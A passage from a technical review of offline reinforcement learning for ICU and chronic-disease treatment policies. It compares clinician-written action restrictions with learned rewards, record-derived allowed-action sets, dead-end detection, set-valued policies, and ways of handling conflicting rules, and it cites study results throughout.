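Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, build a reward from clinical knowledge without collecting preferences. In their system, medR, a language model receives summary statistics about each measurement and chooses the ones that matter for a disease. It does this several times, and measurements chosen often enough go to clinicians for checking. The language model then writes several candidate reward functions as Python code, all with this structure:

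R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ is a health score that rises as measurements approach normal. It gives less weight to old measurements, because a heart rate that was normal 12 hours ago may have changed. C(a) is a penalty for treatment, and λ sets its size. The team picks the candidate that best balances agreement with survival and organ function, low reliance on old measurements, and a preference for improvement with little treatment.

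Rewarding changes in health, rather than good health itself, prevents a policy from accumulating reward by keeping a patient stable without helping them recover. For example, if a reward gives 1 point for every step with normal blood pressure, a policy could collect 20 points by keeping a patient stable for 20 steps. Xu and colleagues suspect that some older rewards cause this behavior. Under medR, a rise in the health score from 0.4 to 0.9 earns 0.5 once, and staying at 0.9 earns almost nothing more.

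But medR also makes Φ shrink with time to discourage long stays, which can cause another problem. When the rewards for a stay are added up, the intermediate health scores cancel. Ignoring discounting, the total is:

Φ(end) − Φ(start) − λ × (total treatment cost)

If the time factor has fallen from 1 to 0.1 by the end of a long stay, a final health score of 0.9 counts as 0.09 and one of 0.4 counts as 0.04. Recovery then adds only 0.05 to the reward, so a policy would score higher by withholding any treatment with a larger penalty. The reward has no separate term for death to offset this. The effect depends on the code that the language model writes, but a hard rule against withholding vasopressors at very low blood pressure would block the most dangerous result whatever the code contained.

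The team tested medR on 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. The table gives scores from weighted importance sampling, where higher is better. For each task, it shows the better of two medR versions.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on medR's reward | −12.4 | −18.4 | −34.7 |

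For dialysis, medR did no better than a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the uncertainty around both scores was large. The gains for sepsis and ventilation also need caution, because another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reward used for scoring. A high score may mean that the two language models produced rewards that favor similar care. Xu and colleagues describe the sepsis result as 77.3% better than the clinicians', but the zero point of this reward is arbitrary, so the percentage has no clinical meaning.

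### Comparing a restriction with a learned reward

A restriction limits which actions a policy may take, while a separate reward defines the policy's goal. A reward model learned from human feedback ranks treatments or outcomes but does not rule any out.

| | Allowed-action set | Reward from comparisons | Reward from recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What clinicians provide | Rules about what they would refuse to do | Choices between pairs | Their past treatment decisions |
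| Mathematical result | A set of actions, C(s), for each state | A score for each action in each state | A score, or weights for chosen terms |
| Data needed | None to write a rule, but records to check it | Many comparisons | Many recorded decisions |
| New patients | The rule applies as written | The model extrapolates | The model extrapolates |
| How to audit it | Read the rule and try it on cases | Predict new comparisons and try test cases | Inspect the weights and predict new decisions |
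| Guarantee | No action outside C(s) | None for individual actions | None for individual actions |

Learning a reward from human feedback takes far more data than restricting actions. One sentence from a clinician can remove a dose for thousands of patients, while the 25 sepsis actions form 300 pairs to compare in every state. Clinicians don't have to judge every pair, because the reward model can infer some preferences from others. If A scores 1 point above B, and B scores 2 above C, the model predicts that clinicians will prefer A to C about 95% of the time. This works only if clinicians' preferences fit a single scale. Even for a single pair, if clinicians prefer one action in 95 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap in scores is still uncertain, ranging from roughly 2.0 to 3.8 points.

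A rule still applies as written to an unusual patient. A reward model may give that patient a sensible score based on similarities to other patients, or it may give a badly wrong one. A neural reward model has thousands of weights that nobody can usefully read, so a team has to test it by checking its outputs. The sepsis team that used discharge summaries plotted its reward for every combination of doses at three levels of severity, which is a good check for obviously dangerous preferences. Yu and colleagues' seven weights are easy to read, but the equal weights show that a readable result may mean little.

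### How each one fails

Training a policy to maximize a learned reward favors treatments that the reward model overrates as well as good treatments. If the reward model scores a rare dose 3 points too high, training pushes the policy toward choosing that dose often. In offline learning, this error adds to the errors in the Q-values.

The raters can also be biased. Someone comparing two completed stays knows which patient died and may overrate the treatment the survivor received. Explanations can sway raters too, as they may have in the Delphi study, so a reward trained on such ratings could favor persuasive explanations over better doses.

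Clinicians' preferences may differ from patients' too. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cholesterol-lowering drugs in which patients and healthcare providers ranked six factors. Patients ranked the method and frequency of taking a drug second and third, while providers ranked them last. Pooling the two groups' answers would hide this disagreement.

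Their own simulation shows that approval can also conflict with accuracy. The system predicted outcomes, such as whether patients would take their medication, in 10,000 invented cases. It learned from simulated approval how much weight to give the patients' and doctors' views. When one group's feedback was unreliable, the system moved almost all the weight to the other group's views, but predictions were most accurate when both had similar weight.

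A restriction fails in simpler ways than a learned reward. The policy can choose a dangerous dose if no rule forbids it, and a rule that is too coarse, such as the 0.75 limit on vasopressor changes, can allow a harmful change or block a necessary one.

After finding a dangerous recommendation, a team that restricts actions can add a rule and check that the rule blocks that action in every state it covers. Fixing a learned reward model requires collecting more comparisons and retraining, which may change recommendations for other patients.

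### Using both

Clinicians can both set constraints and help define the reward. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* proposes this for rehabilitation after a neurological injury. The clinician and patient define the treatment goal, which becomes the reward, and the clinician also sets constraints on the system.

In the sepsis problem, the learned reward would replace the hand-written one in the masked learning target. Errors in the learned reward could still make the policy choose badly among the allowed doses, but couldn't make it choose a forbidden one.

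Writing the rules first also reduces the work of collecting preferences. If C(s) contains 10 of the 25 actions, there are 45 pairs to compare instead of 300. For the bypass patient, for whom the rules left two actions, there is only one pair. Clinicians can then spend their time on difficult choices, such as whether to give a patient a little fluid or none.

The comparisons can in turn reveal missing rules if raters have a "neither" option. Without one, a rater shown two dangerous doses can't reject both, and calling a tie would only record them as equally good. If several clinicians rejected the same dose for similar patients, the team could consider whether a rule should forbid it.

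Xu and colleagues partly combined the two approaches by training medR's policies for sepsis and ventilation with batch-constrained Q-learning, which keeps a policy close to the treatments in the records. But every policy they compared on those tasks used the same algorithm, so the results can't be used to isolate the effect of the limits. To separate the effects, a team could train policies with a survival reward and with a learned reward, each with and without the clinicians' rules, and score all four on the same patient outcomes.

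## Can the allowed actions be learned from treatment records?

Writing rules takes clinicians' time, and the rules cover only what their writers thought to include. Hospital records already contain thousands of decisions by clinicians who were trying to avoid harm, so some teams compute C(s) from those decisions instead. The policy may then choose only actions that clinicians have often taken for similar patients. Yousuf and colleagues' list of ventilator combinations was also based on past decisions, but it was the same for every patient. In the methods below, the allowed actions depend on the patient's state.

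They all assume that common treatments are acceptable and that rare ones are suspect.

### Counting past decisions

The simplest method keeps an action in a state only if clinicians took it there at least n times:

C(s) = { a : N(s, a) ≥ n }

N(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in the training records for state s. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) allow a sepsis treatment action only if N(s, a) is at least n = 5. If no action in a state meets this threshold, they allow the most common one.

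Clinicians gave the aggressive treatment six times in the bypass patient's state, so n = 5 would keep it, as the AI Clinician's cut-off would, and n = 10 would remove it. Ruling out a 10% death rate at the usual 5% significance level would take 29 patients without a death.

The count also depends on how finely the team divides patients into states. Suppose clinicians gave a dose 12 times in one state, and the team splits that state into three, with four of those doses in each. A threshold of five then removes the dose from all three, although the treatment records are the same.

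### A threshold on probability

Counting breaks down when the state is a long list of measurements, because no two patients match exactly. *Batch-constrained Q-learning*, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a remedy for extrapolation error, replaces the count with a model of what clinicians would do. The original version was for continuous actions. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to separate actions such as the 25 sepsis doses:

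C(s) = { a : G(a | s) / max G(b | s) > τ }

G(a | s) is the predicted probability that clinicians choose action a in state s, and the maximum is over all actions b. An action stays in the set if its probability divided by that of the most common action exceeds the threshold τ. For the bypass patient, the aggressive treatment's ratio is 6/161, or about 0.04, so a threshold of τ = 0.1 removes it.

The threshold is relative to the share of the most common action, so the set of allowed actions is smaller where clinicians agree more. With τ = 0.2, if clinicians choose one dose 90% of the time, any other dose would need a share above 18%. The other doses total only 10%, so only the most common one remains. If the most common dose has a share of 20%, every dose above 4% stays.

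The algorithm restricts both the learning target and the final choice of action to this set, as it would with a mask written by clinicians. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives imitation of the most common action. The algorithm still produces a set for a patient unlike any in the records, but that set is only as good as the model's guess about what clinicians would have done.

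The 2019 tests on Atari games used 10 million recorded moves from a partly trained player. Batch-constrained Q-learning beat the other offline methods and did at least as well as the player did without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues compare its behavior to robust imitation and say that only matching the player is often unsatisfactory. These results show that the threshold can prevent a collapse in performance, but not that it can help a policy improve on experienced doctors.

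### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning, the method behind the DeepVent ventilator policy, leaves every action available. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = α [ log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ [ target − Q(s, a) ]²

Here a is the action that the clinician took, and the sum covers all actions b. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so minimizing it lowers the Q-value of whichever action has the highest one. Subtracting Q(s, a) raises the Q-value of the recorded action. The last part is the ordinary Q-learning loss, and α sets the strength of these two adjustments.

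A simpler version in the same paper can lower only the action that the policy currently prefers. If the Q-values are in a table and clinicians chose that action a share p of the time, one full update puts its value below the target by

α (1/p − 1)

For the aggressive treatment, p is 6/632, so the penalty reduces its value by about 104α. With α = 0.1, its value falls from 100 to about 90, still above the usual treatment's 84. With α = 0.2, it falls to about 79, which is below the usual treatment's value, since that treatment has p = 161/632 and is reduced by only about 0.6. The method therefore penalizes rarer actions more without needing a list of them, but someone still has to choose α.

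Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, be no higher than its true value. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for an individual common action can still be too high. The bound also addresses errors from small samples. But if doctors gave a treatment mainly to dying patients and the records omit how ill they were, more records of the same kind would still make the treatment look worse than it is.

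A common action in treatment records can be a questionable one. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, used records of 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. The target for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 7%. Doctors left treatment unchanged in 51.2% of visits where the patient was above the target. The team suggests this may be clinical inertia, caused by short appointments or limited expertise, although some patients may have preferred to stay on their current drugs.

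The team also wrote four safety rules based on guidelines, one of which forbids starting a sulphonylurea, a type of diabetes drug, in patients over 70. The table shows how often each policy matched the doctors' choices, intensified treatment for patients above the target, and complied with the sulphonylurea rule before it was enforced.

| Policy | Matched doctors | Intensified above target | Obeyed the age rule |
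|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | 98.1% |
| Conservative, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 98.7% |
| Conservative, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 98.4% |
| Conservative, with resampling | 41.3% | 76.1% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 1.5% | 97.5% | 93.1% |

With α = 1, the policy learned the doctors' caution and intensified treatment even less often than they did. Resampling, which makes rare actions more frequent in the training data, doubled the policy's rate of intensification, but the policy then broke the age rule more often. Resampling moved the policy away from both the doctors' questionable habit of rarely intensifying treatment and their good habit of following the age rule, because the algorithm treats both simply as common behavior.

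Nambiar and colleagues filtered the resampled policy's choices through all four written rules. The filtered policy could not break any of the rules, and it still intensified treatment in 68.5% of visits where the patient was above the target.

### Falling back on clinicians: children on ECMO

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps blood through a machine that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide when the heart or lungs fail. Few children need it, and there is little written guidance on managing them from which to draw explicit rules. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on about 6,000 hours of records from 78 children.

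Every hour, the policy raises, lowers or maintains each of four settings: the machine's blood flow, its oxygen flow, its oxygen concentration and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. The reward combines a score for brain injury with changes in the patient's stability, which is judged against ranges that physicians chose.

To decide which actions have enough support, the team groups similar hours into 100 clusters and counts how often clinicians took each action in each cluster. An action taken fewer than N times in a cluster keeps the probability that clinicians gave it. The rest of the probability goes to the supported action with the highest Q-value. Suppose a cluster contains 100 hours, in which clinicians kept a setting 80 times, raised it 17 times and lowered it 3 times. With N = 5, the policy lowers the setting 3% of the time, and the other 97% of the time it chooses whichever of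 keeping or raising has the higher Q-value.

This is not a hard restriction. If the three reductions were mistakes, the policy repeats them at the same rate. A count filter would remove them, but it would also remove rare actions that were right, which this policy keeps.

| Policy | Estimated value (FQE) | Disagreed with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Q-learning | −0.18 | 68% |
| Support threshold N = 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
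| Support threshold N = 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Support threshold N = 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

A higher threshold N keeps the policy closer to the clinicians, as Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues intended. They combine the two measures into a balance score, and N = 5 scores best. The score uses agreement with clinicians as its measure of safety. It also rescales both measures by the best and worst results in the comparison, so adding another policy could change it. Clinicians left the settings unchanged most of the time, so a policy that never changed them might rarely disagree with the clinicians and would have been a useful comparison.

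Five recorded uses, the lowest threshold, can also be weak support for allowing an action, because all five can come from consecutive hours of one child's treatment. Each training set has about 40 hours per cluster on average. Counting children instead of hours would be stricter, but with 78 children it might leave few actions to choose from.

The records may also be biased. They include only the first 48 hours for children whose brain-injury scores stayed normal, but everything up to the last assessment for those with persistent or worsening injury. Data from later hours therefore come disproportionately from injured children, which could make treatments used later look harmful. The team says the method needs testing at other hospitals and direct review by clinicians before clinical use.

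### Learning which treatments to avoid

A frequency threshold removes a treatment because it is rare. Another way to use the records is to remove treatments that tend to precede death. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a *medical dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their rule limits how often a policy may choose a treatment that leads there:

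if P(dead-end or death | s, a) ≥ λ, then π(a | s) ≤ 1 − λ

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. Only a treatment certain to lead to one of these outcomes is ruled out entirely.

Nobody can observe those probabilities, so Fatemi and colleagues estimate a Q-value, Q_D, using a reward of −1 when the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Q_D lies between −1 and 0. If it is −0.3, the patient has a 30% chance of dying after this treatment even if every later decision is the best possible. The team proves that a policy obeys the rule if π(a | s) never exceeds 1 + Q_D(s, a). A second network estimates Q_R, with a reward of +1 for recovery, as a check on the first.

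The system raises a red flag on a treatment when Q_D is at or below −0.25 and Q_R is at or below 0.75. It flags a patient's state when the medians of Q_D and Q_R over all 25 treatments meet the same thresholds. The team chose these thresholds because they best separated survivors from non-survivors in the records. A Q_D of −0.25 means an estimated 25% risk of death, so a flag indicates danger but doesn't prove a dead-end.

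The study used 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. In the test data, the system flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

These figures show that the flags predict death, but not that the treatments caused it. Doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply just before the first flag. The treatment may have harmed the patients, or doctors may have been responding to a decline that had already begun. The records also count the end of active care as death, including when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop. Some flags may therefore identify patients whose doctors had already given up hope. Ren and Liao suspected the same problem in their lactate audit.

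The method is weakest for treatments that nobody gives. If no clinician ever gave a tenfold overdose, no recorded death follows one, and the network must estimate the treatment's value without data. Neural networks tend to overestimate such values, which Fatemi and colleagues note leads to fewer false alarms and more missed dangers. Dead-end flags and frequency thresholds therefore catch different problems. Fatemi and colleagues also warn that doctors should never withhold treatment based on a flag alone.

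In a later version, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*) estimate the distribution of outcomes after each treatment and average only the worst part, such as the worst 10%, instead of all of it. This raised warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%. The average of the worst outcomes is never higher than the overall average, so with unchanged thresholds the method can only add flags, and some will be for patients who would have recovered.

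### Letting the clinician choose from a short list

When clinicians restrict the actions, the algorithm chooses from the treatments they allow. Tang and colleagues instead propose a *set-valued policy*, in which the algorithm lists treatments with similar expected results and the clinician chooses one using information that the reward leaves out, such as side effects, cost or the patient's wishes.

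The list has to be safe whichever item the clinician picks, so they define its value by the worst one:

V^π(s) = min Q^π(s, a), over a in π(s)

Q^π also assumes that the clinician will pick the worst item on every later list. If V*(s) is the best value that any policy could achieve from state s, the list is near-optimal when

V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s)

in every state. The margin ζ is the near-equivalence threshold. With ζ = 0.05, a patient whose best possible value is 80 must get at least 76. They chose a percentage because a fixed number of points would matter more for a very sick patient, whose best possible value is low.

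Listing every action whose ordinary Q-value is within 5% of the best lets small losses accumulate over successive decisions. For example, an invented patient has two decisions ahead, and the margin is 10% (ζ = 0.1). The best first treatment is worth 100. The alternative leads to a state where the two options are worth 90 and 81. Ordinary Q-values assume that the best action follows, so the alternative is worth 90 and makes the list. The option worth 81 makes the next list because 81 is 90% of 90. A clinician who picks the lower option both times ends up with 81, well below the 90 implied by the 10% margin.

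Their algorithm avoids this by putting the worst listed action into the learning target:

```
estimate V* with ordinary Q-learning
repeat over the recorded steps (s, a, r, s′):
    list = every a′ with Q(s′, a′) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s′)
    if s′ ends the stay: target = r
    otherwise, if list is not empty: target = r + γ × the lowest Q(s′, a′) in list
    otherwise: target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′)
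    move Q(s, a) part of the way towards target
for each new patient state s:
    show every action with Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)
```

In the example, the alternative first treatment now has a value of 81 and drops off the list.

Tang and colleagues prove that a unique solution exists, and that the algorithm finds it, if rewards are never negative and a patient can never return to an earlier state. The proof that the algorithm finds this solution also requires every action to keep occurring in every state. Their sepsis problem violates both of the main conditions, because death has a reward of −100 and a patient can leave one of the 750 states and come back. Adding the time to the state would prevent returns, but they did not do this in the experiment.

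Negative values also cause a practical problem. If the best possible value is −50, 95% of it is −47.5, which is higher than the best, so no action qualifies. The learning target then uses the highest Q-value instead. With rewards of +100 and −100, this happens when even the best treatment gives less than about a 50% chance of survival, so the method identifies no near-equivalent choices for the sickest patients.

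The sepsis data covered 20,940 patients. With ζ = 0.05, half of the states had more than one listed treatment. Two doubly robust estimates of the lists' value were 84.3 and 89.7, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for a policy that always picks the single best action. Offering a choice lowered the estimated value by about 8% on one estimate and 3% on the other. The clinicians' observed value was 73.1. The reported effective sample size, 2,801 of 4,189 test patients, counts patients with usable records but doesn't measure how unevenly they were weighted, so a few patients could still dominate the estimates.

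The lists often grouped similar amounts of fluid together, although the volumes still differed substantially. The team, which includes a critical care physician, suggests that this grouping makes sense for some patients but not all. In some states, the policy also classed very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as equivalent to no treatment. The researchers suggest that these patients were so ill that the choice made little difference to survival. Alternatively, the data may have been insufficient to show a difference, and a clinician would need to know which explanation was true before taking the list seriously.

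Nobody has yet shown that such lists help patients. *Transforming Healthcare Decision Making Using Artificial Intelligence* (Tang, 2025) describes two tools in use at a Michigan hospital, but one predicts deterioration and the other guides infection prevention.

A team could combine the two arrangements by having clinicians write C(s) first and then having the algorithm list the near-equivalent treatments within it. V* would then have to come from masked Q-learning. Otherwise, a forbidden treatment with an overestimated value could raise V* so much that no allowed treatment is close enough to be listed.

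### How consistent are clinicians?

All these methods require that doctors treat similar patients differently and that the differences affect outcomes. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested this in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, using more than two million hourly records from 33,779 patients with sepsis in two American databases.

They trained 81 models to predict how three severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 and 18 hours. Some models received the patient's state and the doses given in those hours, some received only the state, and some only the doses. If differences in dose affect recovery, the models that received the doses should predict better.

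The models given the true doses were about as accurate as those without them. Park and colleagues then replaced the true doses with zeros or shuffled them at random. Across these tests, the typical error varied by no more than 0.05 standard deviations for two of the scores and 0.1 for the third, the SOFA organ-failure score. Only replacing every dose with the average made the predictions clearly worse, probably because constant treatment at an average dose is so unusual.

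A separate model predicted doses poorly from the patient's state, especially several hours ahead, and did worse for fluids than for vasopressors. The earlier finding therefore can't be explained by doctors always giving the same dose in the same state. Their doses do vary, but the severity scores barely reflected that variation.

Fluids and vasopressors may still matter a great deal. Doctors may vary their doses only within a range where the effects are similar, or unrecorded differences between patients may hide the effects. The models may also have failed to use the dose data well, as the researchers acknowledge. In each case, the records are of little use for ranking the doses that doctors commonly give, and of no use for judging doses they never give. A list of near-equivalent treatments may therefore reflect missing evidence more than real equivalence.

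### Rare treatments and unrecorded reasons

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients whose recorded measurements look alike, and ten patients in each received a very high vasopressor dose. In the first hospital, all ten had narrowed blood vessels in the brain, and doctors raised their blood pressure on purpose. In the second, all ten doses were errors. Because the dose was given to 1% of patients in both hospitals, filters based on frequency treat it the same way in each. A count filter with n = 5 keeps the dose in both. If the most common treatment was given to 25% of patients, batch-constrained Q-learning with τ = 0.1 removes the dose from both. Outcomes in ten patients are unlikely to show whether the dose was appropriate.

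A clinician who reads the ten charts can tell the hospitals apart and write a rule that allows the dose only with the right diagnosis. Because clinicians know why a treatment is given, they can also write rules for cases that have no records. A pharmacist can forbid a tenfold overdose that nobody has ever given, and a hospital can restrict a new drug on the day it arrives. When a guideline changes, the team can update the rule the same day, while the records will reflect the old practice for years.

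Clinicians can't tell from their own knowledge how often their rule would have blocked care, or whether patients did better on 200 mL of fluid than on 400 mL. Both questions require data on what happened to many patients, and the second may require a randomized trial.

A team can therefore draft C(s) from the records and ask clinicians to review it. The clinicians would check the rare treatments that the draft removes, such as the high vasopressor dose, and the common treatments that a guideline advises against, such as leaving diabetes treatment unchanged at an HbA1c above 7%.

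## What happens when the clinicians' rules are wrong or disagree?

Clinicians who write or review C(s) may mistakenly forbid a treatment that some patients need, or disagree about where a limit belongs. The harm from forbidding a treatment depends on how much better it is than the best one still allowed.

### What a restriction costs

The best policy that obeys a rule can't beat the best policy overall, because every policy in Π_C was already available before the team added the rule:

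max V^π(s0) over π in Π_C ≤ max V^π(s0) over all π

V^π(s0) is the expected total reward from the starting state s0. If at least one of the best policies obeys the rule, the two sides are equal and the restriction doesn't lower the highest achievable expected reward. This comparison measures only the stated reward. If that reward counts only survival, a rule that prevents disability can help patients while lowering the expected reward.

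In the two-step example, forbidding X lowers the best total from 10 to 5. If X had been worth only 4, the best policy would have started with B anyway. Forbidding X would then not have lowered the best total for patients who start in s0, even though X would still have been the best action in s1.

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) measures the loss in the same way, by comparing the best policies with and without the restriction, and proves an upper limit on it. One such limit uses the gap in each state between the best action and the best allowed action:

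gap(s) = max Q*(s, a) over all a − max Q*(s, a) over a in C(s)

A policy that always takes the allowed action with the highest Q* loses gap(s) in every state it visits. The best policy in Π_C does at least as well, so

V*(s0) − V_C(s0) ≤ E[ Σ γᵗ gap(sₜ) ]

Here V_C is the best value under the restriction, and the average is over the states that the simpler policy visits. In the example, the gap is 8 in s1 and zero in s0, so the limit is 8, while the true loss is 5. A policy loses the full 8 if the team filters its choices only after training. Small gaps also add up, so a rule that causes a loss of 1 point at every step could cause a loss of 20 over a 20-step stay.

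A real learner doesn't know Q*, which is why a restriction can still improve the policy it finds. Suppose the aggressive treatment for the bypass patient really gives an 85% chance of survival. It is then worth 70, not the 100 that six lucky patients suggest, and the usual treatment is worth 84. An unrestricted learner picks the aggressive treatment and gets 70, while a restricted one gets 84. The best achievable value was 84 all along, but only the restricted learner reached it. In general:

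gain = (loss from errors without the rule) − (loss from errors with it) − (cost of the rule)

For the bypass patient, the gain is 14 − 0 − 0 = 14. More data usually reduces the losses from random errors but doesn't change the loss from a wrong rule, so a rule that helps with 1,000 patients' records could do harm with a million.

### Limits that are too tight and exceptions that are missing

A rule can be stricter than the evidence behind it. For patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe lung injury), the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend a tidal volume of 6 mL/kg over one above 10, with high certainty. That comparison doesn't show whether 8 is harmful, so a hard cap of 6 based on it would go beyond the evidence.

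A sharp cut-off can also be too strict for measurements that normally fluctuate. The panel recommends an initial blood pressure target of 65 mmHg for adults with septic shock, but notes that nobody can hold a patient at exactly 65 and suggests a range, such as within 5 mmHg of the target. A rule that required vasopressors below 65 would switch on and off as readings moved between 64 and 66.

Some exceptions depend on facts missing from the state. The panel suggests giving at least 30 mL/kg of intravenous fluid in the first three hours of septic shock, which is 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient*, a review about patients whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly, notes that the earlier guideline did not distinguish patients with conditions that cause fluid overload. Under the 2026 version, clinicians should consider each patient's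 characteristics. A doctor can do this at the bedside, but a program can't make an exception for heart failure if the state doesn't record it.

Experts may also disagree about what the rule should be. The panel found too little evidence to make a recommendation on methylene blue, a drug that some doctors try when vasopressors fail. Of the panelists, 69% never or almost never use it this way, 23% sometimes do, and about 7% usually or almost always do. A rule written by one panelist could therefore forbid a treatment that another routinely uses.

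A team can combine clinicians' answers by allowing only the actions that all of them accept, or by allowing any action that at least one of them accepts. If one clinician would cap vasopressors at 0.5 and another at 1.0, the first method gives a cap of 0.5 and the second gives 1.0. Under the first method, adding clinicians can shrink C(s) but never enlarge it, and eventually there may be no allowed actions left.

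### When no action is left

Suppose an 80 kg patient with septic shock also has fluid in the lungs. A hard version of the 30 mL/kg rule allows only the highest fluid level, over 530 mL in four hours. The oedema rule allows at most 50 mL, so no action satisfies both rules.

A team can find many of these conflicts before deployment by computing C(s) for past patients and for invented combinations of conditions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also forbids any action that is certain to lead to a state with no allowed actions, and repeats this until there are no more such actions to forbid. Few treatments have certain outcomes, so this would prevent few conflicts in medicine. A shield that forbids every action that *could* lead to such a state might forbid almost every action. The policy therefore needs a default for states where C(s) is still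 empty.

**Ranking the rules** lets the program drop the less important one. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, describe one way to do this. Their higher-priority mask applies wherever it forbids at least one action, and the other mask applies everywhere else. This drops the lower-priority mask even in states where the policy could satisfy both. A version that keeps as many rules as possible would be:

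```
allowed = all actions
for each rule, from most to least important:
    remaining = the actions in allowed that the rule permits
    if remaining is not empty: allowed = remaining
    otherwise: skip the rule and record that it was skipped
```

Ranking the rules can still go wrong. If the one-step rule ranks above the guideline rule for the ventilator patient on 12 mL/kg, the program skips the guideline rule, and the policy can choose 12 again at this step and every later one. A better version would keep only the remaining actions that come closest to satisfying the skipped rule, which here means 10 mL/kg.

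**Keeping the current treatment** avoids sudden changes, but the current treatment may be the problem. A patient who develops a dangerous heart rhythm on a vasopressor dose of 0.786 would stay on that dose. This approach also doesn't work for new patients, who have no current treatment.

**Handing the case to a clinician** makes sense when the decision depends on something the state doesn't include. The clinician has to be available in time and needs to know which rules conflicted. Doctors may start to ignore the alerts if they are frequent.

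A randomized trial at two Philadelphia medical centers shows why clinicians need to be able to reach a person quickly when software blocks an action. The software made it very hard to order warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can interact dangerously with it. Clinicians gave up the order in 57% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But according to Penn Medicine, a review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had been delayed in getting a drug they needed, although none were harmed. The hospitals then switched to having a pharmacist call whenever a clinician orders both drugs. The software in this trial restricted clinicians rather than a learned policy, but an overly strict C(s) could also delay treatment if clinicians relied on the policy's recommendations.

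### Why a wrong rule can go unnoticed

Suppose a rule caps vasopressors at 0.5 for a group of patients who would do better on 0.6. If doctors follow the restricted policy, nobody in that group receives 0.6, so the new records contain no outcomes for that dose. Records from another thousand patients would make the estimates for permitted doses more precise but provide no direct evidence about 0.6.

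Off-policy evaluation can't fill this gap, because it also needs patients who received 0.6. Doctors who override the policy provide some evidence, but they probably do so for unusual patients, who are hard to compare with the rest. A hospital can record the reason for each override and use records from before the rule. If clinicians disagree about which of two limits is better but consider both acceptable, the hospital could run a trial that randomly assigns patients to one or the other.

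A learner that can experiment doesn't have this problem. In *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018), the environment returns a signal that marks bad actions, and a second network learns to predict it. The learner keeps action a in state s as long as

E(s, a) − margin(s, a) < ℓ

E is the predicted signal, the margin reflects uncertainty, and ℓ is a fixed limit. An action that the learner has rarely tried has a wide margin, so it stays available until there is good evidence against it. But clinicians would want a potentially lethal dose to stay forbidden until there is good evidence that it is safe.

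*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) studies how to explore efficiently when the mask is unknown. It assumes that each test shows without error whether an action is allowed, as a simulation might for a change to an engineering design. A patient's survival does not show as clearly whether a dose should be allowed, because the patient might have survived on a different dose too.

### Trying several restrictions at once

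When experts have several plausible rules and don't know which is right, an algorithm can try them all. Mu and colleagues' method, Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning (CSRL), starts a separate learner for each candidate restriction. For example, one learner might have a vasopressor cap of 0.5, another a cap of 0.75, and a third no cap. Each learner chooses only actions its restriction allows.

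For each new patient, or *episode*, CSRL picks the learner with the highest *upper confidence bound*. This is the learner's average return so far plus a bonus for uncertainty:

score = average return + c √(ln h / n)

Here h is the number of episodes so far, n is how many of them this learner handled, and c sets the size of the bonus. Mu and colleagues scaled returns to between 0 and 1 and used c = 1. An invented example after 100 patients shows how the choice works:

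| Learner | Average return | Patients | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Cap of 0.75 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| No cap | 0.40 | 10 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The next patient goes to the learner with no cap because, although it has the lowest average, ten patients are too few to judge it. The bonus is only a rough guide to uncertainty, because the learners keep changing as they gain experience.

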